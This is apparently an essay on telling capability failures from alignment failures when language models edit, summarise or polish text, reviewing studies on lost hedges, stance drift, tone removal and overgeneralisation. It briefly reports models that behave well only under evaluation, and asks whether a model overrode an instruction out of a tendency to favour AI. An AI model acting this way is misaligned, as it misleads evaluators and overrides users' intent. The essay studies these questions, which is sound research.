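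Speech adds a third unknown, meaning, because whether a person accepts a sentence depends on both what they believe and what they take the sentence to mean. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe Davidson's solution as "holding one factor steady". The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent and true, which philosophers call the principle of charity, and uses that assumption to work out what the speaker's sentences mean.

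We can't use Davidson's principle of charity to decide between the two editors. Davidson thought that understanding someone requires assuming that they share our values as well as our beliefs, which gives us a reason to assume that the editor reads English as we do and a reason to assume that it values fidelity as we do. But if we make the first assumption, we must conclude that the editor favours confident prose, and if we make the second, that it can't read hedges.

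He also accepted that several interpretations can fit a speaker equally well. He compared this to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but the pattern is the same. The disagreement about the editor is more serious, because the warmer of two rooms is the same on either scale, but the editor can understand "perhaps" on only one of the two accounts.

### The argument in steps

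The case against relying on outputs can now be set out in full:

1. A record of outputs shows only which rewrites a model gives for which drafts and requests.
2. Each rewrite results from what the model can do together with what it favours.
3. More than one combination of abilities and aims would produce any given record, and some of these combinations blame a lost meaning on ability while others blame it on an aim.
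4. Neither the record nor a preference for simple explanations picks out the true combination.
5. The record therefore cannot show whether the model failed to understand or failed to comply.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that several combinations fit any record, but their proof allows any planner, including ones that no training process would ever produce. It therefore does not guarantee that every record has two *plausible* explanations. Both explanations are plausible for the editor that deletes "perhaps", but other patterns of error may have only one plausible explanation.

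Abilities and aims may not be separate things in a language model. A model need not contain anything like a reward function, and a tendency to drop hedges could count as a weak preference or as a flaw in its editing. Defining an alignment failure by its cause avoids some of this difficulty, since an error can have a definite cause even if nobody can say exactly which parts of the model's behavior reflect its abilities and which reflect its aims.

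### Can new tasks break the tie?

Researchers can choose the drafts a model edits instead of relying on a fixed record. For example, they could replace "perhaps" with "I am only about 60 per cent sure of this". A model that just fails to register the word "perhaps" should keep the longer phrase, while one biased towards confident prose should cut it. Researchers could also ask the model how sure the writer is, or tell it to keep every hedge.

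*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) suggests another kind of test, in which an agent intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour when the outcome is going to happen anyway. An editor that deletes hedges to make the published text sound confident might stop if it learned that another program would delete them later, whereas the hedge-blind editor would carry on. But this inference assumes that the agent adapts optimally to every change, and a model that writes confident sentences out of habit would also carry on.

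A small change can make either explanation fit a result that seemed to contradict it. If the editor cuts the longer phrase too, perhaps it cannot understand any expression of doubt. If it keeps the phrase, perhaps it favours confidence but leaves numbers alone. After enough of these changes, most people would reasonably give up on the explanation, but they would be relying on their own judgement of which abilities and aims are plausible, and that judgement doesn't come from the outputs.

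The reversed pair is even harder to rule out. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, considered an agent that plans the same way across many tasks. An agent that always maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that always minimises the negative of that reward, so we cannot tell them apart by observing more tasks.

New tasks are still valuable when a system's aim and competence are already known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that aims at a known outcome and has learned exactly how two treatments affect ordinary patients. It must then choose between them for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. Two causal models fit all the data from ordinary patients. Under one, the first treatment succeeds in 80 per cent of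 the new patients and the second in 20 per cent. Under the other, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. Watching the AI treat one of the new patients would show which treatment it believes is better, but only because the example assumes its aim and competence.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies models that can respond to signs that they are being evaluated. Passing any finite set of tests shows only that such a model behaves well under evaluation, and it may behave differently elsewhere. For example, a model editing text might keep the hedges in short sentences that look like test questions but delete them from real essays.

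### Assuming some competence

A modest assumption about an agent's ability can help separate its goals from the way it plans, which observing it on more tasks cannot do. Shah and colleagues simulated agents moving around small grids towards rewards. Some of the agents had biases such as short-sightedness. A neural network was trained to infer both how an agent planned and which rewards it sought. In one version, the network started out as a model of a competent planner. For an agent that planned perfectly, planning with the inferred rewards then earned 88.5 per cent of the maximum possible score, compared with 2.6 per cent without that starting point.

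Yet when the researchers rearranged the walls, the network without that starting point predicted the agent's moves more accurately (72.4 per cent against 63.6 per cent), even though it was almost entirely wrong about the agent's aim. These were simple simulated agents, but the result is a reason not to judge an explanation of an editing model only by how well it predicts the next rewrite.

For language models, researchers can measure competence instead of assuming it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, test a model on the parts of a task, estimate how well it could do on the whole, and compare this with how well it actually does:

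goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score its abilities allow − random score)

Suppose an editor choosing at random would preserve the writer's certainty in 50 drafts out of 100. Separate tests of how well a model reads and writes hedges suggest that it could do so in 90, but it does so in only 60. Its goal-directedness is (60 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.25, so it appears to use a quarter of its relevant ability. Everitt and colleagues found that most models available in early 2025 scored below 1 on simple block-building tasks. For example, the models measured a block's height fewer times when measuring was one step of a larger task.

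The calculation assumes that the separate tests cover every ability the whole task needs. A model that can read hedges but fails to use what it has read when writing would score low even if it had no competing preference.

We can conclude more if we assume the agent is more competent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy alone determines an approximate model of its environment. The error in that model falls in proportion to 1/√*n* for goals of *n* steps, so making the goals four times as long halves it. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that where an agent is not competent, a different model of the world can fit the same policy. This is a serious limitation for studying editors, because we ask what a model understood when it has failed. Even where such a theorem applies, it may not reveal the agent's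 inner workings. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that a related result leaves open whether the agent represents the recovered model internally, and if so, how.

### Looking inside the editor

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest another solution with a poker example. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations, but an observer who could read her algorithm would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because they were good or because they were bad.

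A language model's hidden states offer similar evidence. If a probe can read from them how sure the writer is, it is much harder to argue that the model cannot read hedges. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) evaluates agents by both their behaviour and their internal representations. It argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as AI systems grow more capable, because a system with misaligned objectives may still appear competent and helpful.

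Reading Alice's algorithm settles the matter only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. Similarly, a probe might detect the word "perhaps" in the draft without showing that the model connects it with doubt. A model may represent the doubt without using it, so researchers also steer the hidden states to see whether this restores the hedge.

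## Comparing what a model reads with what it writes

People who use a model through a website cannot inspect its hidden states, but they can test its behaviour. In the most direct test, the user asks the model what the author meant, then has it rewrite the text. In a new conversation, the user shows the model the draft and the rewrite and asks whether they say the same thing.

Suppose a model reads the essay on self-driving cars and answers that the writer is against them, though not certain. It then produces the reversed sentence about perks and cons. When it compares the two texts, it reports that the conclusion has changed. It is tempting to infer that the model understood the writer and wrote the opposite anyway, which would be an alignment failure. That inference has four premises:

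1. The model correctly stated what the author meant.
2. A model that can state the author's meaning represents it.
3. The understanding behind the answer was also at work during the rewrite.
4. The model could have carried that meaning into the new text.

If all four hold, inability did not cause the change. The third is the weakest, because answering and rewriting are separate computations. If the draft comes before the request in the prompt, the draft's hidden states are the same in both cases, since a token's state doesn't depend on later tokens. A correct answer shows that those states contain enough information to work out the writer's stance, but the model may only work it out when asked. A model correcting grammar one sentence at a time may never compute the essay's overall stance.

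### Explaining without applying

The third premise is usually safe with people because, as Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's middle line has eight syllables will both define and write haikus wrongly.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions for which *f*\* is the only human interpretation that gives all the correct answers. A good exam works this way. But if models can misunderstand concepts in ways people never do, a model can pass the exam and still have the wrong interpretation. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

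"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, mostly from 2024, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the tasks that required them to produce or edit an example. They also got about 28 per cent of yes-or-no classifications wrong, where guessing would get half wrong.

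In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not. The self-driving car example had the same three results, but GPT-4o probably does not favour bad rhymes. More likely, it could explain the rhyme scheme but did not use that knowledge when choosing words. Correct answers before and after a failed task are therefore not enough to establish an alignment failure.

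A wrong answer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an editing model might reproduce a stance that it cannot name. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models can learn to produce a kind of text without being equally able to understand it. In one of its examples, GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

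A more recent study, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), found a larger gap. It used short stories in which a character is unaware of something, such as a hidden defect in their groceries. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, identified the character's state of mind in 99.4 per cent of cases but predicted what the character would do in only 28.9 per cent. Each question had two options, so a model that simply failed to connect belief with behaviour should have scored about 50 per cent, as if guessing. Something was drawing Llama towards the wrong answer, perhaps the information the character lacked. The study did find that models sometimes base their predictions on world knowledge instead of what the character knows.

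Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its score to 63.2 per cent. Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations for the original gap: the model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from belief to behaviour, or it may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They argue that their results cannot fully settle which explanation is right. Because a reminder is a form of help, an improvement does not show that the model already had everything it needed, and a failure to improve may only mean that it was the wrong kind of help. They tested only fairly small models, and the gap may differ in larger ones.

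One way to strengthen the third premise is to have the model state the author's meaning in the same response, just before it rewrites the text. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports a comparable case in models playing poker. In a third of its errors, Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, stated plausible odds and the correct rule, then announced a decision that did not follow from them. It followed phrases such as "a weak hand" instead of the rule, and its decisions were consistently too cautious. This looks much more like an override than the bad rhymes do, because the model had just stated the rule and its errors leaned in one direction. In another model, such cases made up only 8.4 per cent of errors.

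This version of the test may itself prevent the failure, just as a prompt that supplies the stance may. A model that has been given a rule may also still fail to follow it through a long task. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a simple procedure for checking whether every number in a list is positive. The procedure helped with short lists, but accuracy collapsed as the lists grew.

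### When a model checks its own rewrite

In the final step of the test, the model compares the draft with the rewrite, which models often do poorly. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change of certainty, frequency or precision in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly" with "exactly". Four models then judged whether each altered passage kept its original meaning. In one condition the rest of the passage was untouched, and in the other a model had reworded all the other sentences.

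DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages in the first condition and 60 of 77 in the second. Qwen 3.8 27B wrongly approved 1 of 78 and 27 of 78. The reworded passages may have contained other shifts in meaning, but those would have given the models more reason to reject them. Since an editing model usually changes many sentences at once, the second condition is closer to normal use.

Kaliutau then gave the models a short checklist of changes to look for, covering certainty, frequency, negation and scope. DeepSeek's wrong approvals fell to 1 of 78 and Qwen's to none, so both models could detect nearly all of the changes. Without the checklist, DeepSeek had approved one passage in which "often" had become "always", describing the change as minor. A model that approves a distorted rewrite may therefore have detected the distortion but applied a loose standard for what counts as the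 same meaning.

Changes like the lost "perhaps" seem especially easy to miss. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had seven models judge whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At comparable settings, the verdicts stayed the same after 94.5 per cent of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9 per cent of edits that should have changed them. The models were better at detecting edits that extended a claim to more cases than edits that strengthened its wording, for example by removing a hedge.

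A model that approves its own rewrite may also be making the same mistake twice. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something that met a criterion and then to judge whether it did. Agreement averaged 0.89 when the task was to give a valid example of a concept but 0.60 when it was to list several, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical mistakes from a set that doctors had confirmed. Likewise, a model that treats "perhaps" as an empty word will delete it and then report that the meaning has not changed.

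### Sending a stance through two calls

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind, although it started from an assigned stance instead of an author's draft. They used 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax". They gave a model a proposition, five options from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and the letter of one option. The model had to write an argument of at most 100 words consistent with that stance, without mentioning the option or its label. In a second call, with no memory of the first, they gave the same model the proposition and the argument and asked which of the five stances the argument took.

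The researchers repeated this 100 times for every stance on every proposition and recorded the results in a transition matrix *T*, where *T*ᵢⱼ is the probability that an argument written for stance *i* comes back as stance *j*. The stance preservation rate is the average of the five diagonal entries, averaged again over the propositions. It would be 1 if the model always preserved the stance and 0.2 if it answered at random.

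With GPT-5.4, an argument written for "Agree" came back as "Agree" with probability 0.147, as "Agree strongly" with probability 0.777, and as one of the two "Disagree" options with probability 0.076. It almost never came back as "Neutral". GPT-5.4 preserved the other stances at rates of 0.996 for "Agree strongly", 0.703 for "Neutral", 0.136 for "Disagree" and 0.982 for "Disagree strongly". The average rate across all five stances is 0.593.

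None of the nine models reached 0.7 with the standard prompts. Liu and colleagues sort the errors into patterns. In polarisation, a moderate stance becomes the extreme one on the same side, and in flipping, a stance moves to the opposite side. A neutral stance can also become an opinion. The table does not separately show two rarer patterns, in which an extreme stance becomes moderate or an opinion becomes neutral. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of cases in which the result kept the assigned position (for, against or neutral), whatever its strength.

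| Model | Stance preserved | Polarisation | Flipping | Neutral to opinion | Side preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.244 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.683 | 0.191 | 0.069 | 0.030 | 0.89 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.673 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.593 | 0.328 | 0.018 | 0.059 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.570 | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.057 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-A3B | 0.545 | 0.216 | 0.052 | 0.120 | 0.83 |
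| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.519 | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.016 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.103 | 0.112 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.438 | 0.158 | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 with reflection and more reasoning | 0.775 | 0.119 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.91 |

GPT-5.4 usually argued for the correct side but didn't preserve the strength of the stance. Part of the difficulty may come from the task, since it is hard to show only mild agreement while arguing for something in 100 words, and the prompt ruled out the easiest way, which is to write "I agree". Vagueness about strength should produce errors in both directions, but in all nine models moderate stances became extreme more often than the reverse.

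Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the drift in GPT-5.4. They told the first call to check its argument against the assigned stance and the second to check its answer against the argument, each to revise if necessary. This reflection raised the preservation rate from 0.593 to 0.613. Asking the model to check as an impartial third party raised it to 0.637, and adding a medium level of reasoning raised it to 0.775. The rate for "Agree" rose from 0.147 to 0.722 over the three changes.

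GPT-5.4 could therefore preserve moderate stances much more often than it did by default, without further training. That counts against a simple lack of ability, but it isn't evidence of a competing disposition, because the extra reasoning may just have led the model to use information it already had. The gain was almost entirely in preserving the strength of stances. GPT-5.4 kept the correct side about as often as before, because fewer stances flipped but more neutral ones became opinions. Liu and colleagues increased the reasoning in both calls at once, so these results can't show whether the writing or the reading improved.

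### Nine people read the arguments

To separate writing errors from reading errors, the researchers had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each stance. Each person chose a stance for all 100 arguments without AI help, and the most common choice for each argument became the reference. The researchers counted a writing error if the reference differed from the assigned stance, and a reading error if GPT-5.4's own reading differed from the reference. An argument could have both errors.

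| Assigned stance | Writing errors (of 20) | Reading errors (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | 20 | 19 |
| Neutral | 5 | 13 |
| Disagree | 0 | 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5.4 misread its arguments for one moderate stance and wrote the wrong stance for the other. Human readers read all 20 arguments written for "Disagree" as "Disagree", so GPT-5.4 had written them correctly, but it then read every one as "Disagree strongly". Human readers read all 20 arguments written for "Agree" as "Disagree" too, so GPT-5.4 had reversed that stance when writing. One of these arguments began, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully."

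Individual readers matched the human majority 74.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for GPT-5.4. The comparison slightly favours the people, because each person's answer counted towards the majority. With nine readers and five options, at least two must agree, so even random answers would produce some agreement. This advantage is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In many of its errors, including all 20 for "Disagree", GPT-5.4 chose the right side but the wrong strength.

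Such reading errors are a serious problem for the ask-rewrite-ask-again test. A model may read a mild opinion in the draft as a strong one, write a strong version, and then judge the two texts to match. The final answer would hide the error, and only a human reader or an author who had recorded their stance in advance would catch it.

### Why "Agree" became "Disagree"

The reversed arguments are the most striking result because the prompt supplied the stance, so the model did not have to work out anyone's opinion. Failing to understand an author's text therefore cannot explain the reversal. The model must have misread the instruction, failed to use it, or overridden it.

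Negation is one possible cause. Agreeing that AI should be abandoned means opposing AI, and a model could miss that. Liu and colleagues noticed that flips and misreadings often occurred with propositions containing words like "ban", though they did not measure this systematically. Current models struggle with plain negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one about half the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40 per cent of the time.

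Yoon and colleagues also examined the internals of four open models and found that "not" weakens the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthens those that favour an alternative of the same kind, such as another city. Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. When a model appears not to understand "not", the negation may therefore have had an effect, but one too weak to override a familiar answer. However, naming a city that is not the capital of Spain is a very different task from arguing a position.

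GPT-5.4 wrote all 20 "Agree strongly" arguments on the same proposition correctly, which makes a simple negation error less likely. It could work out what agreeing with the proposition meant, and it did argue against AI. A tendency to favour AI could still explain the pattern if it is strong enough to override a mild instruction but not an emphatic one. Another possible explanation is that mildly agreeing that AI should be abandoned sounds much like wanting it used with care, so the model may have argued for the second position instead of the first.

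One proposition is not enough to decide between these explanations, and this one was unusual. Across all 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 reversed "Agree" only 7.6 per cent of the time. Nine readers were enough to establish how people understood these 100 arguments, but each needed about four hours, so the researchers did not cover more topics. A simple follow-up could replace the proposition with "The use of AI should continue" and assign "Disagree". If the word "abandoned" had confused the model, most of the reversals should disappear. If the model tends to favour AI, it should still argue in favour of AI.

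## Whether instructions, training or greater capability remove the failure

A model that distorts an author's meaning by default may preserve it when asked differently. Researchers test for this through elicitation, using prompts, extra reasoning or light training to bring out an ability the model already has.

### What a better prompt can show

Suppose a model deletes "perhaps" when asked to polish an essay, but keeps it when the request adds "preserve the writer's degree of certainty". The added instruction doesn't explain what "perhaps" means or how sure the writer is, so the model must have inferred that from the draft and its training. It could therefore interpret the hedge even without the instruction.

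The instruction's success makes it unlikely that the model never encoded the writer's doubt, but it does not otherwise explain why the hedge disappeared before. The instruction may have weakened a preference for confident prose, led the model to use information it had not been using, or corrected a misreading of "polish".

A program could also pass by returning every draft unchanged, which would preserve every author's meaning without the program representing any of it. Keeping "perhaps" is therefore good evidence of ability only if the model also polished the draft.

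Sampling several rewrites and keeping the best one has a similar weakness. A model that guesses at random whether an essay is for or against something has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten tries. If the author then picks the faithful version, that choice relies on the author's understanding. The model gives much better evidence of its own understanding if it picks the faithful version itself, or if nearly all its versions are faithful.

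We learn less when a new instruction fails than when it works. If the model still deletes "perhaps", it may be unable to read hedges, it may have a preference too strong for one sentence to overcome, or the instruction may have been poor. Telling GPT-5.4 to check its own work barely improved its stance preservation, and a researcher who stopped there would have missed the much larger gain from extra reasoning. On the conditional analysis of ability, that researcher would not yet have found the prompt that gets the model to try.

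When a model fails under many varied prompts, it is more likely to lack the ability, though an untried prompt might still have worked. A single reliable success is enough to show that it has the ability.

### Does fine-tuning teach or reveal?

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, elicits abilities more powerfully than prompting, but its results are harder to interpret. If a model keeps hedges after training on 10,000 pairs of drafts and faithful edits, it may have learned what hedges are from those pairs. Training reveals an ability only if it draws on something the model already has, as the Codex definition of misalignment requires.

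Researchers could test this by training the model on drafts that express doubt only with "perhaps", then checking whether it also keeps "I am only about 60 per cent sure". If it does, the training probably changed how the model treats doubt in general, and the model could already recognise doubt phrased in other ways. If it keeps only "perhaps", it may have learned a rule about one word.

The number of examples matters too. Twenty essays are enough to show a model what an editor wants, but hardly enough to teach it how English speakers express uncertainty. Researchers could test this by giving the same essays to a much weaker model that fails every test of reading hedges. If the weaker model improves just as much, the examples teach more than they seemed to.

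Even if training clearly removes the failure, that doesn't show what caused it. Training might have removed a preference for confident prose, or taught the model to express doubt that it already encoded but had not used in its output. It might also have taught the model to edit less, which would preserve hedges along with everything else.

### Polishing hostile messages

Chen and Chen (2026) find in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* that a good deal of the difference between models comes from some editing less than others. Their evaluation suite, MEZZO, treats polishing as a channel. A sender in some state, such as anger, writes a message, a model polishes it, and a reader judges the sender's state from the result.

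The messages came from public collections of tweets, online comments, requests and reactions to news. People had already rated them for six social signals: toxicity, politeness, emotion intensity, irony, empathy and distress. Chen and Chen also tracked topic and positive or negative sentiment, which a polisher should leave alone. The readers were models that they trained to predict the human ratings from the original messages. They then defined retention as

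retention = corr(reading of the polished message, human rating) / corr(reading of the original message, human rating)

For most of the signals, corr is a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the reader puts the messages in the same order as the human raters. The toxicity reader reached 0.830 on the original comments but only 0.345 after Llama-3.1-8B had polished them, so retention was 0.345/0.830, or 42 per cent. Because only the order counts, a polisher that made every comment milder by the same amount would still have a retention of 100 per cent.

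The four polishers were small open models: Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B from 2024, and the newer Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The basic request was to polish a message before sending it and keep its meaning. Three also received separate requests to fix only the grammar, to make the message sound more professional, and to polish it but "preserve the writer's exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity". As a control, translation software turned each message into German and back, which rewords it without trying to improve it.

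Under the basic request, Qwen3-14B kept 94 per cent of the toxicity signal, Qwen3-8B 90 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B 76 per cent and Llama 42 per cent. Llama lost toxicity through edits like the one that changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", but it kept nearly all of the irony, empathy, sentiment and topic.

Back-translation changed 21 per cent of the tokens and kept 92 per cent of the toxicity signal. Qwen2.5-7B changed 25 per cent of the tokens and lost three times as much of the signal as back-translation did. A hostile message can therefore be reworded without hiding the hostility, even by an unsophisticated model. This is some evidence that the polishers don't simply lack the ability. But a polisher has to decide which features of a message are faults, whereas a translator can go phrase by phrase and render an insult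 as an insult.

No human readers judged the polished messages. The toxicity model was trained on ordinary comments, so it might have done worse on polished ones because they were unfamiliar. Chen and Chen tested this by retraining the model on messages that Llama had polished. Retraining recovered only 39 per cent of the loss, so most of the information that the original model missed was probably gone from the text.

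### One model obeyed and the other did not, quite

The four requests had very different effects. The table gives the results for the two models at the extremes, with back-translation for comparison.

| Polisher | Request | Tokens changed | Toxicity kept | Politeness kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Grammar only | 3% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | Basic polish | 10% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | Polish, keep tone | 2% | 100% | 99% |
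| Qwen3-14B | More professional | 29% | 60% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Grammar only | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Basic polish | 36% | 42% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Polish, keep tone | 37% | 64% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | More professional | 63% | 28% | 42% |
| Back-translation | None | 21% | 92% | 89% |

Qwen3-14B kept the tone when asked to, but it changed the text even less than it did for a grammar correction. Making few changes is an easy way to preserve tone, so this result shows that the model responds to the instruction, but not that it can reword a furious message without losing the anger. Qwen3-14B reworded heavily only when asked for a professional tone, which required removing the hostility.

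Llama seems to have responded to the same request to keep the tone, although Chen and Chen say it "largely ignored" the request because it went on changing over a third of the tokens. In their figures, Llama kept 64 per cent of the toxicity signal instead of 42 per cent while editing just as much, so it must have made different edits. It also refused to rewrite only 1.1 per cent of the toxicity messages, down from 7.5 per cent under the basic request, when nearly all the refused messages were at the hostile end. The retention scores leave out refused messages. If a refusal counted as the delivered message, the 42 per cent would fall to 31.

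Llama refused mainly the most hostile messages, so it was responding to something that goes with hostility, even if only the swearing. This and the gain from the tone request suggest that Llama detects more of the hostility than its default polish conveys. They don't explain the remaining 36 per cent. Llama may have been unable to find clean wording that was equally angry, or its tendency to clean up messages may have overridden the instruction.

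Chen and Chen explain the difficulty differently. Style guides condemn swearing, shouting and repeated exclamation marks, but these features also show readers that the sender is hostile. Llama removed swearing from 82 per cent of the messages that contained it. Chen and Chen argue that a polisher cannot keep the features that carry tone and remove the careless ones "without a model of the sender", and that neither the instruction nor the text provides one.

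That claim is too strong for the signal they measured. Their toxicity reader agreed closely with the human ratings from the text alone, and the human raters had also judged the sender from the text. A polisher therefore had access to the same cues as the raters. Llama's better score under the tone request also shows that a model can be somewhat selective without more information about the sender.

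The claim is more convincing when it concerns what a sender privately intended. "You absolute idiot!!!" may be an attack or a joke between friends, and a model that sees only that message can't always tell which. It also can't tell whether someone who asks it to polish an angry message would like help calming down. Some of the loss under the basic request may therefore come from a reasonable guess about what the sender wanted, but that explanation doesn't apply once the sender has asked to keep the tone.

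Asking a model to change at least a third of the words and keep the anger would directly test whether it can carry tone into new words. Llama came close to doing this because it reworded so much without being asked. Qwen3-14B never reworded that much, so its high scores can't show that it is better at carrying tone into new words.

### When asking for accuracy makes things worse

An instruction can also backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models, the latest of them tested in March 2025. They looked for three ways in which a summary can claim more than its source:

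- It drops a limit on who or what the finding covers, so a result about certain patients becomes a general truth about a drug.
- It moves a finding from the past tense to the present, so that a treatment that "reduced" deaths in a trial now "reduces" them.
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

One abstract reported that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced, more of those given aspirin than of those given enoxaparin developed blood clots. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" in preventing clots.

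Each model received a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step, or a request that included "do not introduce any inaccuracies". Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds, and the table shows how many more of the summaries did.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
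| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they did not test this.

When these models draw too broad a conclusion, it doesn't always mean that they can't summarise within the limits of a study. DeepSeek wrote 54 restrained summaries of the medical abstracts when asked plainly, but only 13 when asked to avoid inaccuracies. The abstracts were the same both times, so in at least 41 cases it drew a broad conclusion when it was able to write a restrained one.

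The instruction was also a poor test of ability because it doesn't mention scope or tense. A model that treats "reduced" and "reduces" as equally accurate could follow it and still write the broader "reduces". Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers add an instruction to report findings in the past tense. That would test ability more fairly, but none of their three prompts included it.

Lowering the temperature worked better than any of the prompts. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. For models whose temperature the researchers could set, moving from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent. A strong bias toward broad claims should have raised those odds instead, because the broad wording would have been the most probable. In many of the cases where a model wrote a broad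 conclusion at 0.7, the faithful wording was probably the most likely output and chance produced something broader, which looks more like a slip than an override.

### Misreading the scope or liking the sound of it

A later experiment on newer models helps to show whether models broaden claims because they don't notice the change or because they prefer the broader version. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk..."), in the past tense, or with a hedge. The people and models rated, among other things, how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was.

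Both models rated the generic claims as broader than laypeople did, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them as narrower than laypeople did. Changing a claim to the past tense also lowered the models' ratings of its breadth less than it lowered laypeople's. This is evidence of misreading. If tense has little effect on how broadly a model interprets a claim, the model may change the tense in a summary without detecting that this changes the claim.

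The researchers also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Only 6 per cent of people chose the bare generic, but ChatGPT-5 chose it 52 per cent of the time, often because it was confident and easy for non-experts to use. This looks like a preference for the generic wording. DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" 56 per cent of the time, much as people did, although it had rated generics as even more widely applicable than ChatGPT-5 had.

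ChatGPT-5 therefore showed signs of both problems, while DeepSeek mainly showed signs of misreading. Neither model wrote summaries in this experiment, so the evidence about their editing is indirect. Still, the remedy for an overgeneralised summary could depend on which model wrote it. An instruction to sound less confident might help ChatGPT-5, but DeepSeek would need to be told what the past tense implies.

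### Do more capable models fail less?

If models lose an author's meaning because they can't read or express it, the problem should shrink as they get better at reading and writing, whichever company makes them. The problem should depend more on how each company trains its models if training has instead disposed them to override that meaning. In that case, it could persist as models become more capable, or get worse if they become better at producing what raters rewarded.

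These predictions are loose because developers change a model's abilities and its post-training at the same time. A new release that preserves meaning better may understand drafts better or have a weaker habit of improving them. A release that does worse could also have lost an ability.

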